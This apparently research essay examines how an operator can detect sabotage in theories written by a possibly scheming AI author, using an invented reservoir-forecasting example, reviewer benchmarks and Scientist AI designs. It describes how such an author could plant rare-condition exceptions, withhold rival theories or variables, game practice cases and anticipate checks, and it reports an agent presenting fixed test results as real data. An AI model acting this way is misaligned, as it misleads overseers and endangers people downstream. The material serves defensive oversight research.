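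*The Relativity of Induction* (2020) discusses a theorem that a theory's lengths in two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator. Enough data will eventually override any difference this makes to the odds, but not for a rule in a branch that the data never trigger. If the language had one short word for "a third of the runoff in heavy rain on deep snow", the false rule would add only a few bits to the program, and a century of ordinary days would not correct the odds. The operator, not the program's author, therefore has to fix the language and its library of functions before the program arrives.

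The factor of a million also applies only to one particular branch. There may be up to a million different branches of 20 bits, and together they could be as probable as the shortened program. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) claims that the combined posterior of all programs k bits longer than the shortest one is at most a constant times 2^(−k). Its proof doesn't establish this, because its bound on the number of such programs doubles with every extra bit, which cancels the penalty for length. So the operator can conclude that this exception for deep snow is improbable, but not that storms on deep snow follow the ordinary rules.

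### Where deletion fails

The comparison works only if the shortened program is among the candidates, since the estimator can weigh only the theories it receives. The operator doesn't need to understand hydrology to shorten the program, so she can generate the shortened versions automatically and give them to the estimator along with the original.

Constants are harder to check, because changing one does not make the program longer. Suppose, in another invented record, that melt was ordinary in every storm on deep snow with up to 40 millimetres of rain, and fast in every such storm with 100 or more. Any threshold between 40 and 100 fits this record, and 90 takes as many bits to write as 50. On the dangerous day, with 80 millimetres of rain, a threshold of 50 gives a storage of 205 million cubic metres, and a threshold of 90 gives 185 million. The operator should therefore move each constant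 up and down until the fit gets worse, note the range, and calculate the forecast at both ends. The range will be narrow for constants that matter on ordinary days, such as the share of rain that reaches the reservoir.

The most serious failure is that deletion also removes true rules that nobody has observed in action. In the original record, which has no day of heavy rain on deep snow, the evidence supports neither the false runoff rule nor fast melt. The operator can keep both, one or neither, and all four programs fit the record equally well. For the dangerous day, in millions of cubic metres, they predict:

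| Exceptions kept | Predicted storage |
|---|---|
| False runoff rule and fast melt | 185 |
| False runoff rule only | 165 |
| Fast melt only | 205 |
| Neither | 185 |

The correct program includes only the fast-melt exception. But the program with neither exception is the shortest, and if each exception takes 20 bits, an estimator based on length alone assigns it a million times the probability of the correct one. An operator who relies on that estimator removes the sabotage but still gets the forecast of 185 that the author wanted.

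She mistakenly treated length as the only thing she knew. Vitányi and Li note that the prior probabilities in Bayes's rule are generally unknown, and length is a reasonable substitute for someone with no other information. The operator can get other information. If a hydrologist considers fast melt as likely as not because it has happened in a neighbouring valley, its probability should start at one half and stay there, since the record contains nothing that would change it. Geoffrey Webb goes further in *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor* (1996), doubting that a general preference for short encodings makes predictions more accurate.

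If deleting a rule leaves the fit unchanged, the record doesn't support the rule, but the rule may still be true. The operator should keep a list of the rules she deletes for this reason and look elsewhere for evidence about each one. Until she finds it, she should not trust any forecast for conditions in which a deleted rule would have applied.

### How often reviewers find deliberate flaws

A computer can delete the rules, but a reviewer has to judge whether a mechanism is plausible, and reviewers make mistakes. The closest measurement comes from a 2026 benchmark in which auditors had to tell deliberately altered machine-learning research codebases from unaltered ones. The best AI auditor reached an AUROC of 0.77 and identified the right fix 42% of the time, and people working with AI assistance did slightly worse. AUROC is the probability that an auditor rates a randomly chosen altered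 codebase as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unaltered one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

An AUROC of 0.77 would help the operator only a little. Suppose the suspicion ratings for honest and altered programs follow bell curves of the same width. An auditor with this AUROC who wrongly flags 20% of honest programs will catch 58% of altered ones. If the operator started with a 15% probability of sabotage and the auditor did not flag the program, that probability would fall to about 8.5%.

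Earlier experiments with deliberately flawed code also found that reviewers catch some of the flaws and miss a substantial share.

### How often reviewers find ordinary defects

There is much more evidence about defects that nobody is trying to hide. Reviewers' results on these range from nearly perfect to poor, partly because some reviewers reject sound code more readily than others.

Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research*, tested a strict reviewer. AI agents in his pipeline write tools for analysing data from an X-ray telescope. Each tool has to pass automatic checks, which include running its tests, and then a review by a model from another company. Zhou planted 65 defects. The automatic checks stopped 18, and the reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped 46 of the remaining 47, including all 15 cases in which a tool computed a wrong result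 and its tests missed it. But the reviewer also rejected 40 of 69 sound changes, mostly because it considered their tests inadequate.

An approval from this reviewer is therefore much more informative than a rejection. It approved 42% of the sound changes and 2% of the defects that reached it, so a sound change was about 20 times as likely to be approved as a defect. A defect was less than twice as likely to be rejected as a sound change, because the reviewer also rejected 58% of the sound changes. The figure of 20 is probably too high for the operator, since Zhou took 11 of the planted errors from objections that the pipeline's reviewer had raised in earlier work. When he tried eight models as reviewers, they caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects, and the three that caught the most also rejected the most sound changes.

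Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, found the opposite pattern. They collected 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All passed the project's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests or a comparison with the official fix. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. Every combination of model and effort accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes. The largest model, Opus, accepted 67% at low effort and 45% at high effort, and rejected only 2 of the 35 correct changes at either setting.

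Some of these apparent misses may be sound judgements, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes the task description may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks. When Shen and colleagues excluded those changes, they no longer found a statistically significant benefit from higher effort. Even so, an operator told that a reviewer "found no problems" should ask how often that reviewer passes flawed programs and how often it objects to sound ones.

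Reading can also catch defects in programs that come with valid proofs. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) describes an audit of 12 pairs of short programs, each with a clean version and one with a planted defect. All 24 programs had passed their proofs, because the proofs did not cover the defects. The audit detected 10 of the 12 defects and accepted all 12 clean versions. With so few pairs, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 55% to 95%.

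### Size, missing branches and knowledge of the subject

Defects are harder to find in larger pieces of code. Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 changes to public software projects, each with a bug that a person later confirmed. The best AI reviewer, Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in one of its first five comments in 71.9% of cases. The odds of detection dropped by about 41% for each increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a change's size. The odds were 2.6 times higher when a reviewer could see the bug from the changed lines alone, without other files or knowledge of the project. Performance dropped by up to 25.5% in two large private projects, where fewer bugs were visible this way.

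In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the much harder task of searching entire projects for bugs without a specific change to look at. They collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 projects had fixed over 18 months, then had agents examine the code as it was before the fixes. Agents that examined a whole project at once found fewer than 1% of these bugs. Splitting the project into small groups of files, each with its own session, raised the share about tenfold, and the best configuration reached 20.8%. Most of the agents' other findings were also real bugs, which the maintainers had not fixed.

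The kinds of bug the agents overlooked matter more to the operator than the total. Incomplete handling of inputs, such as a missing branch for a case the program should cover, made up 18% of the bugs that maintainers fixed but only 8% of the agents' findings. The agents more often reported faults in existing code, such as wrong arithmetic or a wrong comparison. The reservoir program without fast melt has a missing branch, so an AI reviewer may be less likely to notice that flaw than to notice the false runoff rule.

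Reviewers also need to know the subject. At the telecommunications company Ericsson, a model found the planted bugs in all 15 short and medium pieces of code, but *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) calls these bugs relatively easy. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) separates easy bugs from those that require knowledge of the field. Claude found every bug in every run on five short Python functions with textbook mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years. Four AI reviewers also checked functions, without a specification, whose bugs only someone familiar with the field would recognise. Their detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the function and the model. The false runoff rule is a bug of this second type, because multiplying runoff by one third is valid code and only a reader who knows something about snow can tell that it is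 wrong.

### What people add

Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs in Yang and colleagues' benchmark before the change went into use and missed the other half, so people's 50% detection rate is a result of the benchmark's design. Claude Opus 5 found 64.2% of the missed bugs, so people and the model together would have caught 82.1% of the total. The model was better at finding severe bugs, while people were better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain.

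Other comparisons suggest that people and models look for different things. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's reviews with human comments on 179 code changes. ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the human comments, but about 40% of its additional findings were meaningful. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked scientists to assess AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Several remarked that the AI had opened the paper's code, which they would not expect of a human reviewer. One wrote that if the AI's finding was right, the paper's core data were wrong.

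Giving a person the model's report to start from may not combine these strengths. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an automated review. Those who started from an automated review found a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and they saved no time. The experiment used older models than the 2026 studies did, so a report from a current model might help more. The operator can reduce the risk by completing her own list of rules before she opens the model's report.

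Knowing that an AI wrote the program may not make her read it more closely. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but some passages were labelled as AI-written. Reviewers spent more time on the labelled passages, up to 60% more when the code was complex. The length of their eye movements, which indicates how closely someone reads, was about the same with and without the label. Khojah and colleagues did not measure how many faults the reviewers found. Still, a list that requires an entry for every rule is a better safeguard than resolving to be careful.

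### From research code to a short theory

The reservoir program should be easier to review than most of the code in these studies. It has perhaps 50 lines, while the projects in *PROBE* average 57,000. Its quantities have names and units, and the restricted language rules out files, networks and large tables. A reviewer can see every rule that affects a forecast and can calculate the dangerous day by hand. Reviewers would therefore probably detect sabotage more often in a program like this one than in large projects, though nobody has measured the detection rate for theories of this kind.

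It is still hard to judge whether a rule is true of the catchment, because no specification describes how snow behaves in the way that documentation describes what a web framework should do. Even when a program is short and its names are clear, the reader needs the kind of knowledge that determined whether problems were detected in *The Specification as Quality Gate*. The operator should have a hydrologist read the program, even one who has never written code, before she looks for a second programmer.

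A theory of a large system may also be as long as a research codebase. Suppose a program describes a river basin, with its towns, farms and dams, in 10,000 rules. At ten minutes per rule, a reviewer would need about 1,670 hours, or roughly a working year. A computer can delete each rule in turn and rerun the program against the record much faster, so people need to examine only the rules that the record doesn't support. In a basin with many rare conditions, that list may still be long, and most of the rules on it will be legitimate.

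Dividing the program among several reviewers, as Paina and colleagues divided their projects among sessions, would probably help too, but reviewers could miss how rules in different parts interact. The false runoff rule matters because of how it combines with fast melt, and a reviewer who sees only the runoff functions cannot calculate the resulting storage. Ten rules form 45 pairs, and 10,000 form about 50 million, so no team can examine every combination. Reviewers need to see at least the results of the other parts for the conditions they are examining.

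### Why a suspicious rule does not prove intent

If the hydrologist rejects the runoff rule, the operator may suspect its author, but an honest author could have written the same line. Deep snow does soak up some rain, and an author who had read this might have guessed that two thirds of the runoff would disappear. Asking the author won't reveal whether it was honest, because a scheming author can give the same explanation. The explanation is useful only if it points to a measurement the hydrologist can check.

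Honest work also contains things that look worse than this rule. In Zhou's pipeline, an AI agent wrote test files with fixed scientific results and claimed that the results came from real data. Zhou attributes most of these problems to missing data or to pressure to finish within a limited number of attempts. One of the project's trusted routines, written by a person, mistakenly left out the data from one of the telescope's three detectors. The false stops in the pendulum programs were also honest errors.

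How much the rule should raise the operator's suspicion depends on how often honest authors write such rules, and nobody has measured this for theories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every sabotaged program contains an unsupported rule that lowers a flood forecast, and that one honest program in ten does too. Finding the rule would then raise the operator's probability of sabotage from 15%, the upper end of her range, to 64%. If she had started at 0.1%, the lower end, it would rise to only 1%, and the rule would almost certainly be an honest error.

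## Finding the theories the author left out

The operator can question only the programs she receives. If the author withholds a theory that fits the records as well as the one it submits, she can find support for every rule in the submitted one and still be badly wrong about the next storm.

### Two theories, one submitted

Take again the two equally long programs that fit the gauge record equally well, one in which melt depends only on temperature and one in which it also depends on rain. Suppose that both now allow for errors in the weather forecast, so each returns a probability that storage will exceed the safe limit. The operator approves a gate setting only if this probability is below 0.05. For a coming storm, the temperature program gives 0.01 and the rain program gives 0.60 (all these numbers are invented). Each program still has a posterior of one half, so the estimator's average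 is

0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.305.

The operator rejects the setting. If the author submits only the temperature program, that program gets all the weight, the answer is 0.01, and she approves the setting.

A better estimator would not help, because it can only reweight the theories on the list, and a weighted average always lies between their lowest and highest predictions. If the author submits ten variants of the temperature theory, with flood probabilities from 0.005 to 0.02, no choice of weights gives more than 0.02. More data don't restore the missing theory either, because Bayes's rule multiplies each theory's weight by the probability it gave to the data, and an absent theory's weight of zero stays zero. The operator can check how well the best theory on the list fits in absolute terms, since a poor fit would suggest that something is missing. Here the fit is good, because the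 best listed theory makes the same predictions as the missing one for every recorded day.

An author can get almost the same result while submitting both theories. The rain theory needs a weight of about 0.07 to keep the average above the threshold. If programs of equal length and fit get equal weight, the author can submit the rain program with 14 near-copies of the temperature program, and the average falls to 0.049. The operator should therefore group programs that make nearly the same predictions and assign the starting weight to the group. She also has to compare their predictions for unrecorded weather, or she would put the two rival theories in one group.

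### Withholding a variable

An author can also mislead by choosing which measurements the operator considers. In *Causal Persuasion*, Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026) study a sender who cannot falsify data but chooses which variables a receiver sees and proposes a causal explanation of them. The more demanding receiver in their model adopts an explanation only if the data on those variables rule out every alternative.

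Their main example is an employee who wonders whether an MBA raises earnings. Suppose that it does not. Ability and social skills each raise earnings and make people more likely to take the degree. Job experience also raises earnings. A business school tells the employee about experience. She sees in the data that the degree and experience are unrelated in general but related among people with the same earnings. The only causal diagram of the three variables that fits this pattern is one in which the degree and experience both raise earnings. She wrongly concludes that the MBA raises earnings, even though all the data are true and her reasoning is sound for the variables she knows.

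Her employer has a harder job correcting her. Telling her about ability isn't enough, because among equally able people, social skills still make the degree and earnings go together. The employer has to disclose every common cause. Burkovskaya and Starkov show that establishing a causal link often takes at most two well-chosen extra variables, while dispelling one requires disclosing all the common causes. But no selection of variables can persuade the demanding receiver that causation runs opposite to its true direction.

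In the model, the receiver knows the exact distribution of every variable she is aware of, which no gauge record provides. But the dam's operator still faces the problem of undisclosed variables. She should draw up the list of measurements with a hydrologist before the author starts work. If the author then receives wind and humidity records and uses neither, the operator can ask why.

### A free generator and a neutral estimator

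LawZero's design allows for a component that proposes misleading theories. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide the system into a generator, which proposes hypotheses, arguments and questions, and an estimator, which supplies probabilities. LawZero would give the estimator the consequence-invariant training described earlier.

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as the estimator judges them impartially and the generator can do nothing without the estimator's approval. The generator therefore does not have to meet the same safety standard, which leaves it free to think creatively. They place this in a long tradition of pairing a powerful, untrusted prover with a limited, trustworthy verifier, and compare the estimator to a court that assesses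 the charges the police bring. They also expect that any preferences of its own that the estimator acquired would be harder to hide, because the generator has to express causal mechanisms in a form people can inspect.

The argument works well against false theories. If a generator proposes the false runoff rule, a neutral estimator gives it little weight, because the rule adds length and explains nothing in the record. But the comparison with proofs fails for missing theories. When a prover withholds a proof, the verifier doesn't accept the statement, so the prover gains nothing. When a generator withholds the rain theory, the estimated risk falls from 0.305 to 0.01 and the operator approves the setting. The comparison with a court has the same gap, because a court can't convict anyone on a charge the police never bring.

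The generator therefore has to propose every plausible theory that would change the decision. Bengio's essay *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, which preceded this design, explains why that is hard. He considers a neural network that generates theories in proportion to their estimated posterior probability. If the network includes an incorrect theory that predicts harm, the system becomes too cautious, but comparing that theory with data can rule it out. If the network misses a plausible theory, the system may be confidently wrong about harm, which he calls the "really serious danger". Drawing more theories from the same network does not reveal the gap, because the network hardly ever generates theories to which it assigns a very low probability.

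### What the Explainer adds

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues call the generator the Explainer and the estimator the Predictor. Given a question, such as whether storage will exceed the limit on Friday, the Explainer selects a few statements that bear on the answer. One might be "rain speeds up snowmelt in this valley". The Predictor estimates the probability that each statement is true. The system can repeat this with several sets of statements and average the results. Bengio and colleagues use the Explainer to save computation, not to decide what is true.

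Proposing statements is safer than submitting a list of programs, because a statement can be false and the Predictor must then consider what would happen instead. Suppose the Explainer proposes only "melt depends on temperature alone". The Predictor gives this a probability of one half. If the statement is true, the flood probability is 0.01. If it is false, a good Predictor answers 0.60, because rain is then the likely influence. The average is again 0.305. In general, for any statement s,

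P(flood) = P(s) × P(flood | s) + P(not s) × P(flood | not s).

The Explainer's choice of statements can change the final answer only if the Predictor's probabilities are inconsistent with each other.

The Predictor can also answer directly, without the Explainer, which gives the operator a check on an untrusted author. If the direct answer is 0.3 and the average over the author's programs is 0.01, the author's list probably lacks something. But Bengio and colleagues describe direct answers as potentially incoherent, and as brittle for inputs unlike the training data, such as heavy rain on deep snow. The direct answer also depends somewhat on the Explainer, because the Predictor learns about unobserved facts partly from statements the Explainer proposes during training. If the Explainer never proposes a statement about rain and melt, the Predictor gets less practice in judging one.

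When a hydrologist writes "rain speeds up melt", the training data record that she wrote it but leave open whether it is true. A further rule requires the Explainer to include the truth of such a claim among its statements whenever a question involves the report. The Explainer therefore cannot leave out a recorded theory if the question includes the record. The operator should attach the hydrologist's report, and any published work on rain and snow, to the question.

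This rule offers no protection if nobody has stated the missing theory. An AI that understood the valley better than people do would be most useful in that case, but also hardest to check. In his essay, Bengio also proposes including every human theory, and accepts that the system could still miss theories that humans miss. He expects known theories to start with an advantage, because the system can encode them by citing them instead of spelling them out.

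Bengio and colleagues also require that nobody with hostile intent select the training observations, so the operator must not let an untrusted author choose the records. They acknowledge that their design only partly solves the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows, since some of that knowledge may be impossible to put into words. The same training procedure produces their Explainer and their Predictor. If an operator replaces the Explainer with a conventional LLM, that LLM may omit statements to serve its own goals.

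### The most cautious plausible theory

The operator can check whether any plausible theory predicts a flood, instead of averaging the theories' predictions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) introduces the idea with a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. That member may lose a vote, but if the committee adopts the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, the true probability cannot be higher.

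In practice, some theories are more credible than others, so the rule applies only to plausible ones. Sort the theories by posterior, with the most probable first. Theory n counts as plausible if

P(theory n | data) ≥ α × [P(theory 1 | data) + … + P(theory n | data)],

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the operator fixes in advance. The bound is then

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) among the plausible theories.

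It holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for all decisions and at all times together, on the condition that

α < δ × P(true theory),

where P(true theory) is the probability that the true theory had before any data arrived. The proof rests on the fact that the true theory produced the data. Its posterior may fall for a while through bad luck, but the chance that it ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. If α is small enough, the true theory therefore stays among the plausible ones.

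In the reservoir example, each theory starts with a probability of one half. If the operator accepts a 5% chance that the bound fails, α must be below 0.025, and she chooses 0.02. Both theories are plausible, so the cautious figure is 0.60 and she rejects the setting. Averaging gave the same decision, but the two methods can differ. Suppose later observations count 20 to 1 against the rain theory, which lowers its posterior to 1/21, or about 0.048. The average drops below her threshold, but the cautious figure stays at 0.60 because 0.048 is still more than 0.02.

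| Theories on the list | Average | Cautious figure |
|---|---|---|
| Both, equally probable | 0.305 | 0.60 |
| Both, with evidence of 20 to 1 against the rain theory | 0.038 | 0.60 |
| Temperature theory only | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the last row, the author withholds the rain theory. If that theory is true, its starting probability on the operator's list is zero, and no positive α is smaller than δ × 0. The condition fails, so the bound gives no guarantee, although the calculation still returns a reassuring 0.01. The search that produces the list therefore has to be able to find the true theory.

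The rule can also keep competing theories that no record could distinguish. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory of when harm happens with a theory of when someone records it. The two agree while the recording works, and if α is small enough, both stay plausible until it fails. At the dam, a record that never exceeds 195 million cubic metres could mean either that the reservoir never rose higher or that the gauge cannot read higher. An author who wants approval has a reason to mention only the first explanation.

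Caution can also reduce reward, an effect Bengio and colleagues measured in a simulated gambling task. An agent chose among ten options without knowing the rule that determined their average rewards. A reward above a certain threshold counted as an explosion and ended the round. The researchers ran 10,000 rounds with each of several guardrails, which blocked options whose estimated chance of explosion was too high. With α near 0, the cautious guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it blocked so little that explosions were frequent. For values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail based on the average. The true rule was always among the 1,024 candidates, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a search misses it.

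They leave two relevant problems open. Nobody knows how to limit overcaution in general, because some simple theories fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. There is also no efficient general method for finding the most cautious plausible theory.

### Interpretations written after the data are known

Checking how well a theory fits the data gives little protection against sabotage if the theory's author has already seen those data. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) analyse a persuader who cannot change the data but offers a listener a way of interpreting them. The listener adopts whichever interpretation makes the data most probable.

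In their example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor wants to predict whether the sixth will succeed. Before seeing this record, she considered every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. The rate is in fact constant, which makes the chance of another success 4/7, or 57%. A persuader suggests that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count, which raises the chance to 4/5, or 80%. The investor adopts this false interpretation because it fits the record better, giving the observed sequence a probability of 1/12 (8.3%), compared with 1/60 (1.7%) for the true one.

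It fits better because the persuader placed the change exactly where the failures stopped. The investor can partly correct for this by considering the other changes the persuader might have proposed. Suppose she gives half her belief to a constant rate and divides the rest equally among the four points where the rate could have changed. Her forecast, averaged over all five possibilities, is then 70%, still well above 57%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam likewise report that their main results hold qualitatively when listeners average over interpretations.

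More data may not protect the operator, because a longer record gives the persuader more points at which to place a change. False interpretations are also persuasive when the data are very random, because the true one then fits poorly. Listeners in the model cannot come up with interpretations themselves, much like an operator without a hydrologist.

An author of a reservoir program could use the same method. After seeing two floods in the record, it could claim that they no longer count because a forest was replanted soon afterwards and changed the catchment. The forest may really have been replanted, and the program may fit the remaining years very well. The operator can guard against this by withholding some flood years until the author has delivered a first version, because the author cannot invent a reason to discard floods it has not seen. This also deprives an honest author of its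 most informative data for a while, so the operator should release those years afterwards and require a justification for every change the author then makes.

### Rival authors

The simplest way to find a withheld theory is to ask other authors. Suppose each author has a 30% chance of failing to submit the rain theory. If five authors work independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.3^5, or about 0.2%.

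However, five copies of one model are not independent. They learned from the same data, and if the model is scheming, they may share an aim and withhold the same theory. Copies can also make the same omission without scheming, as Aguilar Martín's tie-break experiments showed. If there is an even chance that the five authors behave like a single author, the chance that all five fail is about 15%. Models from different companies may also share some omissions, because they learn from much of the same text. A hydrologist, or a flood model that predates LLMs, is therefore likely to add more than a sixth copy would.

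Economists disagree about how much competition reveals. In Zhou's *Collective Sampling* (2023), a decision maker keeps learning until all the senders agree to stop. Adding senders, or making their aims less aligned, leads to more information. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) cites settings in which competition increases disclosure and others in which it reduces it. It studies the zero-sum case, where one sender's gain is another's loss, and a sender who is hurt by a partial picture would rather reveal the truth. Schwartzstein and Sunderam are less optimistic about competing interpretations of known data. Each persuader tries to offer the interpretation that best fits the data, so the winning one tends to make the data look unsurprising, and the listener learns too little from the data.

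The operator should therefore avoid a contest for the best fit. She can credit a second author only for a program that fits about as well as the first author's but gives a clearly different forecast for some storm, or for new evidence, such as a measurement from a neighbouring valley.

### Asking for the most alarming theory

One of the rival authors can receive a more specific task. The operator tells it to assume that the planned gate setting causes a flood, and to write a program in which this happens and which still fits the record. She sets a limit on the program's length and on its errors. Bengio suggests a similar search, in which a neural network generates theories on the condition that harm follows. The system rejects the action if it finds a theory for which

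P(theory and harm | action, context, data) > threshold.

For the rain theory, this probability is 0.5 × 0.60, or 0.30.

If the author finds a theory, the operator can use it without trusting the author, because she can calculate the program's length, errors and flood probability herself. If the author finds nothing, she learns less, since the author may not have tried. She can measure the author's ability on practice cases, using valleys where hydrologists know of a dangerous mechanism and removing every mention of it from the material. Suppose the author finds the mechanism in 90% of these cases, and she initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a plausible alarming theory exists for her own valley. If the author then finds none, that chance drops to about 4%. A scheming author could do well on the practice cases and hold back on the real one, in which case 4% is too low.

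An author may also want to cause alarm. Someone who wants the reservoir empty before a drought could submit a program that makes frightening predictions, and almost any rule about weather that has never occurred will fit the record. The operator should ask a hydrologist how probable the proposed mechanism is before giving the program a starting weight. If the mechanism is absurd, the program's weight will be too small for it to count as plausible.

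### Searching every program in a small language

If the language is very small, the operator can search for alternative theories without an author to write them. Suppose she considers rules of the form "when rain exceeds R and snow exceeds S, multiply melt by f", with 20 values for R, 20 for S and eight for f. This gives 3,200 possible rules and about 5.1 million programs that combine two of them. An ordinary computer can run all of these programs on 10,000 recorded days within hours. Allowing three rules makes the search about a thousand times longer.

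The search will usually find too many theories. If a rule's conditions never occurred in the record, the rule fits the record perfectly, whatever the value of f. If f can be anything from one quarter to eight, the forecasts for the dangerous day described earlier range from 177.5 to 255 million cubic metres. The operator learns from this range that the record barely constrains the melt on such a day. An author who submitted a single program could have hidden that from her. If a hydrologist rules out values of f above four, the highest forecast falls to 215 million cubic metres.

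The search also misses any theory that its language cannot express. Bengio hopes for a stronger result in richer languages, a mathematical proof that no theory exceeds the threshold. He mentions branch and bound, which his collaborator David Dalrymple proposed to explore. This method calculates an upper limit on the risk for a group of theories and, if that limit is low enough, dismisses the group without examining each member.

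### Choosing what to observe next

Once the operator has two theories that disagree, a new observation may decide between them, but LawZero's system would not seek one out. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that when two theories fit all past observations equally well, the system averages them and has no incentive to resolve the uncertainty by acting on the world. This is meant to help make the system safe, and it leaves people to choose what to observe.

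The most useful observation is one where the theories' predictions differ by much more than the measurement error. Another ordinary day is useless, because both theories predict the same storage. A storm on deep snow would distinguish them, but it may not come for years, and the operator must not hold back water during a storm to see what happens. Instead, a hydrologist can run a small, safe experiment by sprinkling 60 millimetres of water on a plot where the snow holds 250 millimetres, on a day at 5 degrees, and collecting what runs out. In the invented catchment, the temperature theory predicts 20 millimetres of melt and the rain theory predicts 60. If the measurement error is about 5 millimetres, a result of 58 leaves almost no doubt that the rain theory is the better one for this plot, though the plot may not be typical of the valley.

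If the plot loses 100 millimetres of snow, both candidate theories are wrong, and the operator knows that her list is incomplete even though nobody has proposed the missing theory. She should also take some measurements in conditions where all the candidates agree but the record has no data, such as heavy rain on frozen ground without snow. The candidates may agree there only because they came from the same author.

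## Deciding whether to use the theory, and for what

Suppose the reservoir program has met the conditions on its form and passed its tests, a careful reading has found no flaws, and no known rival theory contradicts it. Each of these checks can still miss a flaw, so the operator has to decide whether to use the program. Her decision depends partly on what she would use it for.

### What remains after two checks

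Take two of the checks, with invented numbers. One in a hundred programs from this author contains sabotage. The tests catch 60% of the sabotaged programs, a reader catches 40%, and neither ever rejects a sound one. Let p be the starting probability of sabotage and m the share of sabotaged programs that pass both checks. For a program that has passed both, the probability of sabotage is

p × m / (1 − p + p × m).

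The catch rates alone do not determine m, because it also depends on whether the tests and the reader miss the same programs.

| Relation between the misses | Sabotaged programs that pass both | Probability of sabotage after both pass |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24% | 0.24% |
| The reader catches only what the tests catch | 40% | 0.40% |
| The author foresees and avoids both | nearly 100% | nearly 1% |

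The tests miss 40% of the sabotaged programs, and the reader misses 60%. If these misses are independent, 24% of the sabotaged programs get past both. If the reader notices only flaws that the tests would have caught anyway, 40% get through, and if the reader catches exactly the programs that the tests miss, none do. A reader who knows about snow is therefore more useful to the operator than another batch of similar tests.

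The catch rates are irrelevant if the author foresees both checks. The operator would have to measure them on flaws that colleagues planted, and colleagues don't normally design a flaw to get past her particular test days and reader, whereas a scheming author may.

For a program that controls the gates, she should assume that the probability of sabotage is nearly 1%. Suppose that a sound program saves water worth one unit and a sabotaged one causes a flood that does 200 units of damage. On average, she gains only if the probability of sabotage is below 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. She could therefore go ahead at 0.24% or 0.40%, but not at nearly 1%. She should be cautious even if she isn't sure that the program's author can foresee the checks. If a third of sabotaged programs come from authors that can, and the misses are independent for the rest, the probability already reaches 0.5%. A scheming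 author also has the most reason to study the checks when the stakes are highest, so the lower figures are least reliable for those programs.

The result also depends on her starting estimate. If she starts from 15%, the upper end of her earlier range, the chance of sabotage after a pass is 4.1%, 6.6% or nearly 15% in the table's three cases. A pass is weaker evidence, too, if the checks reject sound programs. If they rejected half of them, the 0.24% would double.

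Testing on randomly chosen days works even if the author foresees it. If the operator draws 2,000 test days at random after delivery, from the same kinds of days on which she will use the program, the author has at most a 1.8% chance of escaping detection in every test and still affecting at least one of 100 uses, as calculated earlier. But this limit doesn't cover kinds of storm that are missing from her record, and the storm she fears most may be one of those.

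### One program, three uses

The harm a sabotaged program can do depends on how its predictions are checked before they affect the water. The operator could use the program as a source of ideas that people check with new tests, as a forecast that she weighs against other information, or as an automatic gate that approves or blocks settings without her. The harm values below are again invented, and the gain from a sound program is set to 1 in each row.

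| Use | Cost if the program contains sabotage | Highest acceptable probability of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Source of ideas | 1 | 50% |
| Forecast that a person weighs | 20 | 4.8% |
| Automatic gate | 200 | 0.5% |

A program with a 1% probability of sabotage is good enough for the top two rows and not for the bottom one.

The program needs hardly any assurance if it is used only as a source of ideas. A hydrologist who reads in it that rain speeds up melt can test the rule by sprinkling water on a plot of snow. If the rule is false, she has wasted some field work. Even a sabotaged program can be useful in this way, since the version with the false runoff rule also contained the true rule about fast melt. She must make the measurements herself rather than get them from the program's author, and she should not assume that the program's list of ideas is complete.

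If a person weighs the forecast before deciding, the program needs tests on the relevant kinds of days, someone to read its rules, and a second source whose forecast would differ if the program were wrong. On the dangerous day, the operator sees the program's 185 million cubic metres next to the hydrologist's range of 195 to 210 million and does not approve the setting. The cost of 20 in the table assumes that she catches nine in ten such false forecasts. After a year of accurate forecasts, she may stop asking the hydrologist. The program then in effect controls the gate automatically, although she still approves each setting, and the cost is 200 again.

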